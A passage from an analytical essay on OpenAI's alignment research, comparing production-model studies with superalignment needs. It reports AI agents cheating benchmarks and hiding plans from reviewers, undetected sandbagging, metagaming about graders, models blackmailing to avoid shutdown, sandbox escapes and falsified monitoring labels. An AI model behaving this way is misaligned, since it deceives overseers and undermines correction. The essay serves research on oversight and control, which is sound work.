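| Newer | 60 | 30% | 60% | 24 |
| Newest | 40 | 10% | 45% | 22 |

The critic helps more with each agent, adding 20 percentage points for the oldest and 35 for the newest. A company that looked only at this improvement would conclude that its oversight method was working better and better. Yet engineers with the critic miss more than half of the newest agent's faulty changes. Fewer faults get through in total, because the newest agent makes fewer mistakes, so the company is better off if all the faults are accidents. If an agent ever inserted a fault on purpose, its chance of getting away with it would have risen from 30% to 55%. (The researchers would also have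 to count false alarms.)

The design also has gaps. The company never ran the changes that its engineers originally rejected, so the sample leaves out the most obviously bad ones. Accidental faults may also be easier to find than deliberate ones, so the researchers could have a model plant some subtle faults, much as contractors did for CriticGPT. The largest limitation is that somebody has to recognise the faults within a year. The study therefore covers work that people can't judge today but can judge later, and doesn't cover work that nobody will ever be able to judge.

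### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI already has some of what such a test would need. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of two of its coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search an entire codebase and run the code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, and it also reviewed every change made inside the company. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz presents this as "scalable oversight in practice".

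The team deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. It wanted comments with the highest expected value, which it calculates as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take up an hour of an engineer's time, checking a reviewer's comment about it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm also reduces trust, which is as bad as losing another 10 minutes. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take up only 10 minutes, the threshold is 75%. Withholding comments below the threshold is sensible for a product, since engineers will ignore or switch off a reviewer that wastes their time. But it also makes the absence of comments weaker evidence that the code is sound. OpenAI uses more sensitive checks during training, where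 false alarms do less harm.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. Authors alter the code after 46% of those comments, and after 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures show how useful engineers find the comments, but they are a poor measure of accuracy because an author can ignore a correct comment or make a needless change in response to a wrong one.

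In a more controlled test, Trębacz and colleagues varied how much reasoning an AI reviewer could do and counted how many known issues it found in code. An earlier AI reviewer had raised these issues, and people had confirmed them. The new reviewer found a large share of the severe ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, which supports the old hope that checking work is easier than producing it. But as they cut its reasoning, its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. Cutting the reasoning is a crude way to widen the gap between the reviewer and the model whose code it checks, so the result is only a mild warning about overseeing AI-written code.

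The reviewer does a real task. The test only partly meets the condition of hidden ground truth, because it contains no fault that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also did not measure a capability gap. The reviewer and the code's author are the same underlying model, so OpenAI expects their abilities to rise together. That may prevent a gap between them, but it does not address the gap between the model and the engineer who must decide whether to trust the review.

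These tests also did not compare engineers who had the reviewer with engineers who did not. The team considers it a serious risk that people will treat a clean review as a guarantee, and such a comparison would help measure that risk. Engineers who read less carefully when the reviewer finds nothing could catch fewer of the faults it misses than they would have caught without it. The team saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which is the kind of delayed evidence the imagined study depends on. But the team gives no figures, and better coding models could have produced the same improvement.

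OpenAI has since had an AI reviewer make most decisions about whether its coding agents may act outside their sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the reviewer approved harmless actions on real internal traffic. Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test whether the reviewer blocked them, so the study used partly artificial cases for that. A combined study would often have too few real cases as well, since the failures that matter most are rare in real work.

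### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research is a real task, and the Superalignment team planned to hand most of it to AI. OpenAI still has a version of this aim. Its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. The target covers AI research in general, so OpenAI could meet it without having a system whose alignment research people could trust.

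Anthropic has published the more detailed tests. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents worked on scalable oversight. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. They recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven. The measured gap and objective score let the agents' human overseers see at once whether a method worked, but humans overseeing a superintelligence would not have these measures.

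In August 2026, Chen and colleagues in an Anthropic fellowship programme tested automated researchers on ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small open model, and shared their results. Each method got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor.

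The researchers measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then scored the method by the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 40% but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not get a good score by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret from the agents.

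On all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

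Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each winning AI method was the best of about 150, which inflates its score. The headline results also leave out a drop in scores for following instructions, which fell on all ten failures and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test could not detect a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points.

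A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. None of these attempts became a winning method, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The same project includes an early test in which a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the unfinished model 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released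 Opus 4.8.

This test used a near-production model and a measured gap between the weaker and stronger models, so it comes closer to a combined study than most. But the gap was tiny, and the researchers did not widen it. The alignment score came from Petri's artificial conversations, and nobody knows what such an audit misses. The experiment therefore shows that a slightly weaker model can improve a stronger one's audit results, but not whether it could recognise a hidden fault in the stronger model.

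### Who checks the automated researcher?

The plan to automate alignment research is circular. People want help because they will be unable to check the work of more capable systems, but they may also be unable to check alignment research done by such a system. If they accept a flawed method because it looks sound, developers may use it to train the next model, which then does the next round of research. This can happen even if the system doing the research intends no harm.

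A model might also hold back deliberately. Anthropic reported in *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (March 2025) that models of the time could underperform on machine learning experiments and research decisions without being detected by monitors given only written instructions.

Chen and colleagues respond by limiting the automated researcher to problems where fixes can be tested on a benchmark instead of judged by a fallible person. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated research is dangerous mainly where human judgment is the only check. This is a good reason to automate the easily measured part of alignment research first. But people still have to choose the benchmarks, and new or rare failures have none. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take much longer and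 alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

Developers can also make the research easier to check. In the same project, each agent had to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, and could not change it afterwards. Another AI compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. These rules stop an agent from inventing a convincing explanation for a lucky result. They don't catch a method that does what its paper describes but makes models safe only in the situations the benchmarks cover.

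A better reply, I think, would be to test the people who do the checking.

Researchers could give reviewers 40 research reports, half of which contain an error planted by a model, and count how many errors the reviewers find. This test is not circular, because the researchers know where the errors are. If reviewers caught 12 of the 20, a company would know not to rely on their approval alone. In June 2026, Anthropic published *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, a framework for related tests that covers threats such as sandbagging on alignment research. Reviewers who do well on planted errors could still miss a kind that nobody had thought to plant.

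### What a safety case can rest on

OpenAI may soon have to state what its evidence about oversight proves. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

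The proposed documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would repair training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

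*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of the review process. A member of another team looks for holes in the safety argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether these measures would be enough but thought they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

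Production evidence can support several of the claims in such a case. A developer can show that its sandbox held when its strongest models tried to escape. OpenAI now has teams of models attempt this continuously. People can recognise an escape without understanding the model's work. Replaying a past incident can show how quickly a monitor responds to known behaviour. Business Today reports that in OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, the alert came around 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. Records from real runs can also show whether staff answered alerts on time. Developers need to gather all of this evidence again for each more capable model, but it supports the claims directly.

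Developers need other evidence to claim that the monitor would catch a model able to hide its misbehaviour, or that graders reward sound work on tasks people cannot judge. They need tests in which the overseer's ability is known, the ground truth is hidden from the overseer, and the gap in ability between overseer and model takes several sizes. The weaker model that caught reward hacks in OpenAI's training runs is a useful precedent. Confessions could add evidence, but researchers would need the same kind of test to know how often models leave something out.

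Claims about a model's alignment are also difficult to support with audits alone. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a security exercise with no permitted solution. Those tests should help catch that behaviour in the next model, but they do not show what else the audits miss.

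OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during research, but more on alignment in deployment. A safety case for deployment would therefore depend more on claims about alignment, which production evidence supports least well.

The dissent report has a similar weakness because the dissenter may be unable to judge the technical work behind the safety case, particularly if AI did much of it. A company could check this by adding a known flaw to a practice safety case and seeing whether the dissenter finds it.

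In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross common capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on monitorability. Such a milestone would be more informative if it specified how capable the monitor was relative to the model, because a model that an equally capable monitor can read may still be able to deceive a much weaker one.

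## What does each side predict for OpenAI's research record, and what does the record show?

By December 2026, OpenAI had been publishing safety research without its Superalignment team for more than two years, and had been publishing on its alignment blog for a year. If studies of production models are enough, they should have helped OpenAI predict and prevent the failures of its later models. If they neglect the superalignment problem, that neglect should be visible in the topics OpenAI chose to study.

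Few people on either side have written down predictions that could fail, so most of those in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Prediction | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Production-linked studies are enough | Forecasts stay accurate from one generation of models to the next | Inferred |
| | Failures in current models give warning of failures in later ones | OpenAI and Boaz Barak, in general terms |
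| | Fixes also prevent related failures that nobody trained against | Inferred |
| | Findings change what the company trains and releases | Pachocki, who says OpenAI will withhold further scaling as needed |
| They neglect the superalignment problem | Publications cluster on failures that users or monitors can see | Inferred |
| | Few studies combine a capability gap with ground truth hidden from the overseer | Inferred |
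| | Fixes stop one form of a failure and leave others | Joe Carlsmith, as a pattern to test for |
| | Long-range work moves to outside grantees or future AI researchers | Inferred |

Both sides expect OpenAI to plan to hand alignment research to AI, so evidence of such a plan doesn't favor either one. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) had already set out the goal of an aligned system "that can help us solve all other alignment problems" a year before the Superalignment team existed. It also called the company's approach iterative and empirical, so experiments on current models don't indicate a change either.

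Both sides can also expect models to score better on alignment tests that people know how to grade. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, reports large improvements of this kind but still calls superalignment an unsolved problem. He thinks developers are doing alignment "on easy mode" as long as they can read and understand what their models produce.

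### Forecasts and early warnings

OpenAI's forecasts have a mixed record. Its simulations of deployment typically estimated how often a behaviour would occur to within a factor of about 1.5, but they covered four fairly similar models and underestimated one behaviour by a factor of 21. The bigger test was whether models' reasoning would stay monitorable. In March 2026 OpenAI called models' poor control over their own reasoning reassuring, but by September GPT-6 Astra had far more control than its predecessors. This was more a misleading trend than a failed forecast, because OpenAI had never promised that control would stay low.

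Early warnings did better, and the clearest case is metagaming, the habit of reasoning about graders and oversight. OpenAI studied it in o3 and then saw it increase during more recent training runs as well. It also persisted after alignment training. In a test that gives the model an impossible coding task to see whether it will falsely claim success, the metagaming rate fell only from 62.1% before that training to 58.3% in the released o3.

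OpenAI's explanation for the recurring habit is that a model can score better on almost any task by working out how its grader behaves, so a large amount of reinforcement learning may tend to favour such reasoning. If that is right, there is reason to expect the finding to hold for later models, which is necessary for learning about one generation by studying the previous one.

The same study also shows how the evidence could disappear. During training, o3 began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was checking its work, and the researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice. They are now using the metagaming that models still write down to validate other ways of detecting it, in case later models stop doing so.

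OpenAI gave two other warnings in 2025 that seem accurate in hindsight. After its scheming study with Apollo Research, it wrote that the field was "unprepared for evaluation- and training-aware models with opaque reasoning". In a separate study of misalignment, it said that reading chains of thought was useful at the time but might not remain so. Astra's reasoning did become less informative the next year. But OpenAI did not predict when the decline would happen or how large it would be, and critics of relying on production models had the same worry, so the warnings' accuracy counts only a little in favour of the defenders.

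### Whether fixes carry over

The two positions make opposite predictions about fixes, so this comparison is the most useful. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, in which a model tries to do the task it has been given, from value alignment, in which it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar or adversarial. A developer can improve goal alignment by correcting failures one at a time, but a fix that also works in situations nobody trained for has to improve value alignment.

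OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested one possible fix in situations less and less like its training data. The fix was based on the idea that models may misbehave partly because they have read so many stories about AI misbehaving. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, and another copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the misaligned one. A third copy received neither set. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training that might mask the effect.

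On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, including one built from ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception, the two sets of documents mostly had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. In tests where the models acted as agents, the average differences between the three were not significant. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better than the copy trained on documents about aligned ones. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that either kind of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour from later training.

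A developer who used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the fix worked. The experiment used one small model and one set of documents, and OpenAI remains interested in other versions of the idea. Still, the result is a fairly direct example of a fix that stops working as the situation becomes less like the training data.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic. In early 2025, Leike was nervous enough about models trained heavily by reinforcement learning to write an internal memo. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on tests, o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then tried a simple fix, adding some example data, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. According to *Alignment is not solved*, this kind of misconduct by agents fell to essentially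 zero in Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there in later models.

How far it reached is less clear. Leike's main measure is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. Anthropic later admitted that its audits had not warned it of the misalignment behind its 2026 cybersecurity incidents. In July 2026 it also published case studies of frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used in AI monitoring. It classed these as agentic misalignment, which had fallen to zero in its earlier tests.

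The polemical essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that OpenAI keeps making mistakes in alignment training. It counts at least three, beginning with GPT-4o's flattery of users, which it traces to training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But it also calls the three mistakes completely distinct. OpenAI may have fixed each one properly and still made a new one, so the count is better evidence of poor foresight than of fixes that were too narrow.

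Published evidence on fixes tends to support the critics. Fixes usually work in the situations that developers test, but there is little evidence that they work in very different ones. OpenAI's best counterexample is GPT-6 Astra, which behaved better than its predecessor on a test built from the Hugging Face attack and in simulated everyday coding. Part of the improvement in coding may reflect weaker monitoring.

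### Changes to training and release

The record better supports defenders' claim that findings affect decisions. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model after employees' use exposed failures that its tests had missed, and it built new tests from those failures. As part of its work on scheming, it added sandbagging and undermining safeguards as two research categories in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that after OpenAI found it had accidentally graded some chains of thought, it kept its policy against doing so and began improving the internal processes that should have prevented the mistake.

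The main counterexample is Astra, which OpenAI released despite its reduced monitorability. Even so, production-linked studies plainly influence what OpenAI does, which most theoretical work on superintelligence cannot match. But this influence does not show that the same studies would help with work nobody can judge.

### What OpenAI chose to study

Sorting publications by the question the researchers set out to answer, rather than by team or model, helps show where the research is concentrated. OpenAI publishes its safety work on its main website, its alignment blog and a site for system cards, as well as in academic papers, so named examples are more reliable than counts.

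Many of OpenAI's best-known studies since May 2024 examine what current models do wrong and how to detect it. In March 2025 OpenAI described a training run in which the model discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all the training environments. Other examples are the scheming tests, the simulated deployments, Sheahan's search for conversations that upset users, and LASER, a method on OpenAI's alignment blog that uses low-compute classifiers to help reasoning models find the conversations most worth evaluating. Nearly all of this work concerns misconduct that a user, a grader or a monitor can recognise.

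Other studies, mainly the tests of monitorability and of models' control over their reasoning, examine whether overseers will still be able to monitor later models. These studies look further ahead than a study of one deployed model, and they are the strongest reason to doubt that OpenAI only studies problems that have just occurred.

A smaller body of work deals directly with how a weaker party can judge stronger work. Former members of the Superalignment team published CriticGPT and the prover-verifier games in mid-2024, and OpenAI continues this research with its AI code reviewers. Trębacz defines scalable oversight as making sure that people's ability to verify code grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. She calls the gap that opens when verification falls behind "the oh no zone", and thinks coding assistants have already put developers there. So OpenAI kept studying the question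 after it dissolved the team, although now mostly for code.

The 2023 superalignment announcement set a higher standard. In it, OpenAI said that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that the field needed "new scientific and technical breakthroughs". The blogger Zvi strongly endorsed this passage in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. AI code review is useful engineering, but it has not yet shown that an overseer can check a system much more capable than itself.

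OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists nine items dated from 7 October to 9 November 2026. Three are about particular models, two are about detecting misaligned agents or stopping AI workloads, and one is an update to the rules for model behaviour. The other three deal with deceptive influence or business fronts, protections for teenagers, and standards for access. No title suggests a study of how to supervise work that people cannot judge. However, this is a small sample from the month after a series of serious incidents, and a company would publish most of its technical research somewhere other than a news page.

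OpenAI's publications therefore focus mostly on visible failures, as critics would predict. But someone who believed in learning from production models would choose the same topics, so this focus doesn't show whether the effort is misplaced.

Few studies ask a weaker overseer to judge work whose faults only the researchers know, and that is more telling. Sheahan's project contains one of the closest examples since 2024, almost as a by-product. She had o1, o3 and GPT-5 rate how misaligned replies were on a scale from 0 to 7, and compared their ratings with those of human experts. Some of the replies came from GPT-5, so o1 was judging a more capable model's work, without seeing the correct labels.

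The more capable judges caught more of the real problems, which is good news for monitoring, but it also means the weaker judges missed more, which is the difficulty superalignment researchers worry about. The published scores combine replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they do not show how much worse o1 did on GPT-5's replies, where the capability gap was wider. Human experts supplied the labels, so the test covers only faults that people can recognise. OpenAI could turn this into a proper test of oversight by weaker judges with few additions, which makes the shortage of such tests harder to excuse.

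### Looking for misalignment inside the model

Some of OpenAI's research belongs to neither side. The most important example is a 2025 study of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. A model trained to give wrong health advice may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's researchers found the effect with several kinds of bad advice, both in models without safety training and in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

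OpenAI's researchers looked for the cause in the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it works. Activations are hard to interpret directly, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them down into a large set of features, many of which people can understand. For example, a feature might be active whenever the text is about a certain subject or in the voice of a certain kind of character.

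The search had two steps, which *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) also describes. The researchers first compared the model before and after the harmful training and selected the features whose activity had changed most. They then strengthened or weakened those features while the model generated text, to find out which ones affected its behaviour. The second step matters because a feature can change along with misbehaviour without causing it.

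Several of the features corresponded to misaligned characters. One, which the researchers called a "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, and adjusting it could make a model more or less misaligned. Apparently the narrow training had made the model more likely to write as a kind of character found in its earlier training text, rather than teaching it many separate bad habits.

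OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity had fallen most and found several that could realign the model when the researchers restored them. Suppressing many of these features in the original model did much less to misalign it, so the loss of helpful features seems to explain only part of the misalignment.

This approach is attractive for superalignment because a developer who can find misalignment in the activations does not have to judge whether a million lines of code are sound, or trust the model's written reasoning. But the researchers identified the relevant features with the help of answers that people or graders could recognise as bad. Nobody knows whether the same features would be active in a model whose dishonest work was too subtle for anyone to recognise.

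When o3 took misaligned actions in the metagaming tests, OpenAI found no sign of the earlier study's misaligned persona in its reasoning. The researchers read the reasoning text but did not check the model's activations, so the feature linked to that persona could still have been active. If it was not, an alarm based on it would have missed the misconduct.

The study's history also shows why sorting research by team would be misleading. OpenAI had used sparse autoencoders to find 16 million patterns in GPT-4. Sutskever and Leike co-wrote the paper on that work with seven others, and it came out shortly after both had left (Willison, 2024, *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*). A method from the Superalignment period thus helped explain misbehaviour in a version of GPT-4o. OpenAI has since explored a related approach, training sparse models whose internal workings may be easier to follow.

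### Long-range work inside and outside the company

OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research led by the UK's AI Security Institute. Critics could see this as OpenAI paying others to do the long-range work it no longer does itself.

OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* offers between $250,000 and $445,000 a year before equity. At those rates, the $7.5 million would pay 17 to 30 such researchers, roughly the size of the Superalignment team when it ended, for only one year, not counting computing power.

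The grant is weak evidence that long-range work has moved outside OpenAI. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for superalignment research in December 2023, when it still had its own superalignment team. Outside researchers are free of some commercial pressures, so a company might reasonably fund them regardless of its internal research. The grant would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had stopped studying long-range questions itself.

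Long-term research at OpenAI has not stopped, according to the advertisement. The Alignment Oversight team studies "long-term questions about how increasingly intelligent systems can be supervised, constrained, and corrected", and builds oversight systems that OpenAI uses now. But its projects usually last three to six months and aim to improve future models directly. A question that needs three years of work before producing anything useful would fit badly into that schedule. Researchers could still make progress on it through a series of short projects, if somebody kept choosing them with that question in mind.

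Both sides share OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher, so it does not help to decide between their positions, but a reader's comment on *Alignment is not solved* describes one way the plan could go wrong. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle errors of judgement, which could affect anything from how an experiment's code is organised to which results seem worth reporting.

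### Other laboratories

Anthropic's alignment blog makes a fuller comparison possible. Anthropic listed 24 research posts there from December 2025 to July 2026. Going by their summaries, three deal mainly with overseeing work that the overseer cannot readily judge:

- an automated search for better weak-to-strong training methods
- a study of unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out a model's skills without human labels, and of training on easy problems in the hope that it carries over to hard ones
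- a framework for testing defences against models that sandbag on work such as alignment research

Most of Anthropic's other publications deal with auditing, monitoring, training methods or the causes of misbehaviour. So Anthropic also publishes much more about the faults of present models than about supervising stronger ones. In 2025 it named production-ready alignment evaluation as one of its alignment team's top priorities, and it and OpenAI evaluated each other's models.

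Anthropic more often than OpenAI builds models with known flaws and tests whether auditors can find them. AuditBench, for example, contains 56 models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours. Such tests have a known answer that is hidden from the auditors, which studies of real use lack, but they usually don't involve a large capability gap between auditor and model. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic relied less than OpenAI on chain-of-thought monitoring and did not make preserving it a top priority.

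Google DeepMind gives oversight a more prominent place in its published plan. Its April 2025 paper on technical AGI safety lists "amplified oversight", its term for scalable oversight, as one of the main ways to build an aligned model, and adds monitoring and access controls in case the model is misaligned anyway. In 2024 its researchers also tested debate with judges weaker than the debaters. The plan describes intentions and does not show how the laboratory divides its staff or computing power.

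OpenAI is therefore not alone in focusing heavily on current models. It stands out for how much it has relied on reading chains of thought, and for how little work it has published since 2024 with an explicit, measured gap between overseer and model.

### What publications cannot show

A lab that publishes few papers on a problem may still have worked on it. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 focusing its scalable oversight research on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear way to score an answer, and made little progress. His team does not know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct labels do not benefit from reasoning, so its methods have little to improve. Without his essay, outsiders might have taken the lack of results for a lack of effort. OpenAI could have had similar failures that it has not described.

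Publishing habits can also make research appear to have grown more than it has. OpenAI started its alignment blog for work it "otherwise wouldn't have" published, including ideas too early or too narrow for a paper. The number of posts since December 2025 may therefore reflect a new willingness to share small results as much as an increase in research.

Changes to OpenAI's teams in 2026 are also poor evidence. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that the company reassigned the members of a team formed around September 2024 and gave one person the new role of "chief futurist". TechCrunch describes the team as OpenAI's internal unit for alignment, but OpenAI's blog had already mentioned separate Alignment and Safety Systems teams, both hiring, so the closure did not end the company's alignment research.

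The dispute over the Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, is harder to resolve. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, different people lead work on different subjects, but the accounts disagree on whether a single team still exists. Because the team's task was to assess dangerous capabilities, neither account is much evidence about research on supervising superintelligence.

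OpenAI's allocation of computing power would be a better guide than its team names, but the company has not published it. In August 2026 Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted by Zvi, that OpenAI had moved a large amount of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems. He gave no figures. The shift could include a large increase in work on weaker overseers, or almost no increase.
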